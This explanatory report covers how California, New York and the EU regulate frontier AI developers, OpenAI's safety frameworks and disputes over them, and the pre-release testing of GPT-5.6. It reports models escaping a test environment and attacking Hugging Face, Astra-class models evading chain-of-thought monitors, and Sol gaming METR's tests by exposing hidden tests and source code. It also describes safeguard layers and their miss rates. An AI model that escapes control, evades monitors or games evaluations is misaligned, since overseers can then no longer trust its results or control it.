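# What governments expect of OpenAI and other large chatbot developers: transparency, safety testing and release decisions

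## Who can make demands of a chatbot developer, and with what force

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public as chatbots. Since 2023, governments have asked these companies to publish safety rules, test models before release, allow outside reviews, protect minors, report incidents and respond to investigators. Some of these demands are legal requirements, some are conditions a company accepted in return for something it wanted, and many are requests that companies can refuse without penalty.

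OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the largest of these products. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, gives a figure of 1.2 billion. The number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. One person with two accounts or devices could therefore be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

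### Model, product and release

A model is the trained core of a chatbot, a huge set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, though each law sets the threshold differently. ChatGPT is a product OpenAI built around its models, with a chat window, accounts, web search, filters and monitoring. OpenAI can replace the model without changing the product's name.

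The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. Under its *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". A company that markets a system built on its own model takes on the duties for both. The same applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Act has no separate category for them, but the European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system.

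Many legal duties start when a developer releases a model, making it available to people outside the company. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) counts a frontier model as deployed once the developer lets anyone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Handing it over mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer can let outside testers work on a model for months without having deployed it. In the EU the duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, and earlier research and prototyping are exempt.

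The rules are less clear for models that a company keeps for its own staff. The EU AI Act recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but the relevant duties should always apply to models that pose systemic risk. California is more direct and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

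Developers had their own release practices before any legislature took an interest. One is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or to defeat its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. In an update for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) described how outside specialists had red-teamed GPT-4, released in March that year. They put questions about weapons of mass destruction to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to build such a weapon, but that the model made obscure public information easier to find and understand.

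Such results go into a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A safety framework is more general. It is a developer's published rules for which dangers it assesses, what level of danger requires it to act, and what it then does. OpenAI announced its own, the Preparedness Framework, in the same 2023 update. A staged release opens a model to a small group before the public, which gives the developer or a government time to find problems while few people have access.

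### Why one chatbot has several regulators

Most of the laws that apply to ChatGPT were not written for chatbots. The service handles personal data, so data-protection authorities can act. OpenAI sells subscriptions to it and makes claims to customers, so consumer-protection agencies can act too. ChatGPT also searches the web, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in a press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it now counts as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

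The threshold for this designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number for ChatGPT's search function alone at 159.1 million. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security, among others. It must also undergo independent audits and give outside researchers access to data. Because OpenAI has begun selling ads in Europe, it will also have to publish a repository of them.

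The search-engine label fits only part of ChatGPT. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that the risk assessment must also cover the chat function, since the DSA extends to "related systems", but they treat the point as open. The Commission has previously limited a designation to part of a product, designating Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. Until the question is settled, a single answer from ChatGPT may fall under the AI Act because of the model that produced it, under data-protection law because of what the user typed, and under the DSA because of the web pages it ranks and cites.

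### What each kind of authority can do

The demands rest on five kinds of authority, and a refusal costs very different amounts under each.

| Source of authority | Who uses it | What it can require | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law on consumers, personal data and online services | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, European data-protection authorities, European Commission | Documents and answers, an end to deceptive practices, lawful handling of data, risk assessments | Lawsuits and court orders; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover (or €20 million, if higher) under EU data-protection law and up to 6% under the DSA; in some cases an order to stop processing data |
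| AI-specific statutes | California's attorney general; the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models | Published safety rules, reports on new models, incident reports; in the EU also evaluations | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in the EU, which can also restrict or withdraw a model |
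| Conditions attached to a corporate deal | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Safety and governance arrangements inside the company | Opposition to the deal beforehand, legal action afterwards |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | A licence before controlled chips, software or technology go abroad | Refusal of the licence, fines, criminal prosecution |
| Voluntary commitments | White House, governments that host AI summits, government testing bodies | Testing, early access, public reports | No legal penalty; possibly worse relations with the government and stricter law later |

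Regulators used general law first because it required no new statute. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority and the FTC both acted on ChatGPT under rules that predated it. Such laws work well for making a company answer questions, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they mostly cover deception, injury to consumers and misuse of their data. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, though it can do so later if the company breaks the order that ended the case.

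AI-specific statutes regulate the model itself, but their penalties vary widely. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business, at least until the violations added up. State AI laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that conflict with federal policy, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

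Governments can impose conditions on a deal only when the company needs their permission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They let OpenAI turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025, after it had accepted terms on safety and governance. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so the two attorneys general had no similar conversion on which to impose terms.

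Export controls were designed for goods and technical know-how that cross borders, and in AI they have mainly affected chips. They can also cover models. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### From promises to law

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider creating an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Congress did not create such an agency. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models describes its arrangements as voluntary and, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett,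 2026), expressly rules out using the order to set up mandatory licensing.

What the companies gave instead, two months after the hearing, was a set of promises. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

1. Red-team new models, with outside experts as well as staff, for dangers that include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and societal harms such as bias.
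2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other means by which people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its capabilities, limits, safety evaluations and suitable uses.
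7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described the companies' commitments to the White House as non-binding, and the text of the commitments specifies no inspector or penalty. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others on the market at the time. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

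It is hard to tell how much the promises changed. OpenAI says it had already red-teamed GPT-4 and published two system cards before July 2023. In the next three months it red-teamed its image generator, DALL-E 3, to see whether it could help with weapons, published a system card before adding that model to ChatGPT, and joined other developers in a working group on confidential warnings about dangerous capabilities. Some of this was new, but much of it continued what OpenAI already did, which may be why it could agree so quickly.

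President Joe Biden put some legal force behind the effort on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs and share their red-teaming results. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, the same number California later chose for SB 53. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The July 2023 promises remained nominally in place because the order had not created them, but the federal reporting duty lost its legal basis.

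Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House text had provided for tests and reports but had no rule for what should follow a bad result. In Seoul, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

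Developers' promises to publish information have been written into law more fully than their other promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires a report with each new frontier model, which can be a system card. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but said it was acting because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill calls it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to secure them against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

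Rules on labelling AI-generated media have moved more slowly. Article 50 of the AI Act covers labelling, but the Commission did not issue guidelines on it until 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. California passed an AI Transparency Act, then postponed it beyond the original date of January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

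Developers can still largely choose whether to reward outsiders who find flaws, exchange warnings with rival companies, or work on climate or cancer. In Seoul, companies promised to hold back a model that is too dangerous. California's SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop, but it penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. The Seoul promise is therefore binding in California to the extent that a company has written it into its framework.

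## Writing a safety framework the company can be held to

California's SB 53 lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety framework, then requires the company to follow it. New York's law and the EU's Code of Practice take the same approach, though the Code has more requirements for what the framework must contain. OpenAI has already faced two public accusations of breaking its own rules, which give some idea of how this works in practice.

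### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. A startup that trains a frontier model has lighter duties, such as a short report with each release.

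The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
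- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Harm that builds up across many separate conversations, such as damage to users' mental health, falls outside the definition.

A large developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's best practices.
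2. Setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them.
3. Applying safeguards according to the results.
4. Reviewing the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outside assessors.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering.
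8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, the events that the law requires it to report.
9. Making sure through internal governance that all this happens.
10. Managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company that promised to consult outsiders when it thought that useful would arguably have addressed outside assessment.

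The duty to follow the framework is much firmer. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

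SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report what the law requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, so a watchdog group that spots a breach can do little more than publicise it. Employees who work on these risks are more likely to know of a breach, and the law bars developers from punishing them for telling the attorney general.

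Earlier drafts of the California law were stricter. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made summaries of internal-use risks confidential. According to the California Assembly, a previous version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check that developers followed their own rules. The enacted law does not require audits. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it.

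In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law is much narrower. It allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reporting.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. As passed, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, using the same computing and revenue thresholds and requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The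 act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

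Signatories to the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, quotes a definition of that term as going beyond best practice. A regulator could therefore object that a framework is too weak even if the company follows it perfectly, whereas SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable ground to object.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. The developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers. It goes ahead with a model only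 if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

METR's cyber tier shows how specific such a rule can be. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must protect the weights to a named security standard before building such a model. Before releasing it, the developer must also have in place identity checks for users who want the advanced hacking abilities, and monitoring for misuse. METR warns, however, that the Code does not prescribe any of these tiers or safeguards. A company has to argue that its own choices are state of the art, and the AI Office decides whether to accept that argument.

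### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU's Code requires. It applies to models OpenAI has released that meet the Californian or European definition. It also applies "in some cases" to internal models, where it covers the risk that they get round oversight.

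The process starts with OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, which covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, including a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. The definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which California's SB 53 counts as well as deaths. The omission may not matter much, since OpenAI says elsewhere that its term includes catastrophic risk as California defines it.

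OpenAI then sorts the risks into the same four areas as METR's example. It has tiers for three of them.

| Area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Gives help equal to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
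| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade several kinds of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from control |

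OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in an election. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring use after release will address it better than testing a model beforehand. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for risks from AI that improves itself.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with pass marks set in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, consultations and outside evaluations before making a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI will not release a model with unacceptable risk without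 further safeguards. When it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop being true.

The safeguards are the vaguest part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI has committed to different measures for each tier, but the published text doesn't list them. OpenAI promises only to tailor its measures to a model's capability and how it releases the model. It gives examples of how it looks for problems, such as automated filters, human review and investigations, but doesn't link any of them to Tier 2 or Tier 3. It also says it "may" seek input from outside experts. An outsider could show that OpenAI had released a model with no safeguards, but would struggle to show that the safeguards were wrong for the tier.

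### Two frameworks at one company

OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework when it published the new one. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and said the new one applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

The two differ in what they measure. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates models as High or Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It uses no computing threshold and has no general category for loss of control.

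The older Preparedness Framework is more exact than the Frontier Governance Framework about what must follow from a rating. Under it, OpenAI may not release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) noted in February. Yet OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 obliges it to follow. A false statement about the Preparedness Framework could still break the law, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

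### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

The first dispute came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had not yet written the Frontier Governance Framework, so the dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. In the system card for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

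The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out one set of those safeguards. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required protections against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

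OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the text, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, it had explained that the extra protections were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

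The rule as OpenAI explained it makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage by itself. But the explanation made a safeguard depend on something OpenAI could not measure directly, and it appeared in the same document that announced the release. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international tests of autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified its rules before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project's side of the argument, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler didn't either.

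Under SB 53, if OpenAI said it had followed its framework and was wrong, it could defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

No court has had to decide this question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The issue returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

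### The missing tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In the second dispute, the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Forlini. It instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that framework's highest cyber rating, Critical.

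OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The reply did not explain why the tiers were missing.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but it did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. SB 53 is stricter, because a large developer's release report must summarise the assessments it made under the framework the law requires, and their results. OpenAI could argue that its High and Critical ratings meet this requirement for cyber and biological risks. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness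 Framework has no rating for it.

The Astra system card does report that models of the Astra class could evade the systems that monitor their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This happened mostly in tests where the model was told to evade them, and seemed largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. The description of Tier 2 for loss of control includes evading such monitors, but it also requires reliable evasion of several kinds of test and expert-level work on long tasks. Readers cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI would put Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2, or whether it tried to decide.

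California did act against OpenAI that autumn over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance as the legal grounds, although the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a claim under SB 53. The older laws allow the state to seek court orders that would change how OpenAI works, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. SB 53 provides only for a fine. No public SB 53 case appears to have followed from either of the Midas Project's complaints.

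The attack also fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53.

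### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". One objection is that if a company is penalized only for breaking its promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

Anthropic is the best example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of detailed commitments to add safeguards, or pause, when models became dangerous enough. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could change them without breaking SB 53. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, three months after the watchdog accused it of breaking the more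 detailed of its two documents. The timing looks bad, though a company that answers to both California and the EU also has an ordinary reason to write a separate legal document.

The law cannot be the only cause of vague frameworks, because they were vague before anyone could enforce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%, though the criteria may be too strict for a young industry.

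Competition also discourages precise promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The policy was voluntary, so fear of a Californian fine probably does not explain the change.

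Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a modest penalty for breaking a promise is better than none. In 2025, under the older system, xAI wrote an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher writes, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model made for programming, and no law let anyone challenge that. Today California's attorney general could take such a case to court if the rule were in the framework the company published under SB 53.

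Vaguer rules are harder to enforce. Google promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the old ones still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. Outsiders could not check which evaluations Google had run or whether they were enough. The audits in the earlier version of SB 53 might have settled such a question, but they would not have helped where a company had promised very little.

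The policy writer Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write the right standard into law. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules, but would not leave them to the companies either, and points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. AI has no such body. The EU's "state-of-the-art" test is the closest equivalent in force, and its value depends on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its framework is not good enough.

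## Testing a model before release

A developer has to measure what a new model can do before applying its safety framework to it. Regulators also want to know whether the safeguards work and how the finished product responds to ordinary users. Each of these needs its own tests, because a model that reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon may still contain extensive knowledge of viruses, and may still give terrible advice to someone in distress.

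OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the tests work. It is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI gave them to a small group of approved partners on 26 June 2026 and released them to the public on 9 July.

### What the model can do

A capability test gives the model a set of hard tasks and compares its score with a pass mark, which often comes from human experts. Testers want to know how much the model could help a criminal who got past its safeguards, so they may test a version without safeguards or count every refusal as a correct answer.

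OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI thinks novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill, so its four tests cover failed experiments and the knowledge scientists gain through practice. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Task | Pass mark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions; the model must pick every true statement and no false one | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% |
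| ProtocolQA | 108 written answers on errors in published lab procedures | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80%, the experts' consensus | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on unpublished lab procedures | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.0% |

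GPT-5.6 passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated the whole family as High as a precaution. GPT-5.6 scored below the older GPT-5.5 on the last two tests. OpenAI suspects that these tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, though a score of 48% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

A written test cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory. OpenAI accepts this and says studies of people doing laboratory work might change its conclusion. OpenAI also ran three tests for its higher rating, Critical, which concerns new threats and work that a model completes without human help. In one, Sol predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Sol scored 0.529 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, below the pass mark of 0.600, and it also fell short on the other two tests.

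In cybersecurity, Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hacking puzzles, which put it well above the High mark. To check for Critical, OpenAI tested whether Sol could attack well-protected, real software without human help. The targets were widely used programs, including Firefox and Chromium, the project Google Chrome is based on. Sol had the source code, research tools and enough computing power to follow many leads at once for days. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and wanted reproducible proof that an attacker could exploit it.

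OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs in browsers and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". Sol searched widely enough, but it was weak at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

OpenAI describes all its capability results as a lower limit, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might get more out of a model. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used a specialised version of the model to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer.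 This doesn't contradict the June finding that the model could not break a browser, since the version was different and researchers were using it. But a regulator would have been wrong to rely on the June finding for long.

### METR's estimate of 11 hours, or 270

METR tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol works alone on software. It used the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

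METR (2026) could not settle on a figure because Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

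- about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- about 71 hours if METR discards them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks

METR, the outside evaluator, does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

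### Whether the safeguards hold

GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards:

1. OpenAI trains the models to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones.
2. In Sol and Terra, programs called activation classifiers watch the model's internal calculations for patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming. They can pause the answer while another system checks it.
3. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a reasoning model, which can block the answer.
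4. Automated systems, and sometimes people, look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the user.
5. Only vetted users get the most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI tests some layers of its safeguards separately. On a set of examples chosen to be hard, the filter and reasoning model together caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases. Although they missed almost one cyber case in five, OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will make little progress.

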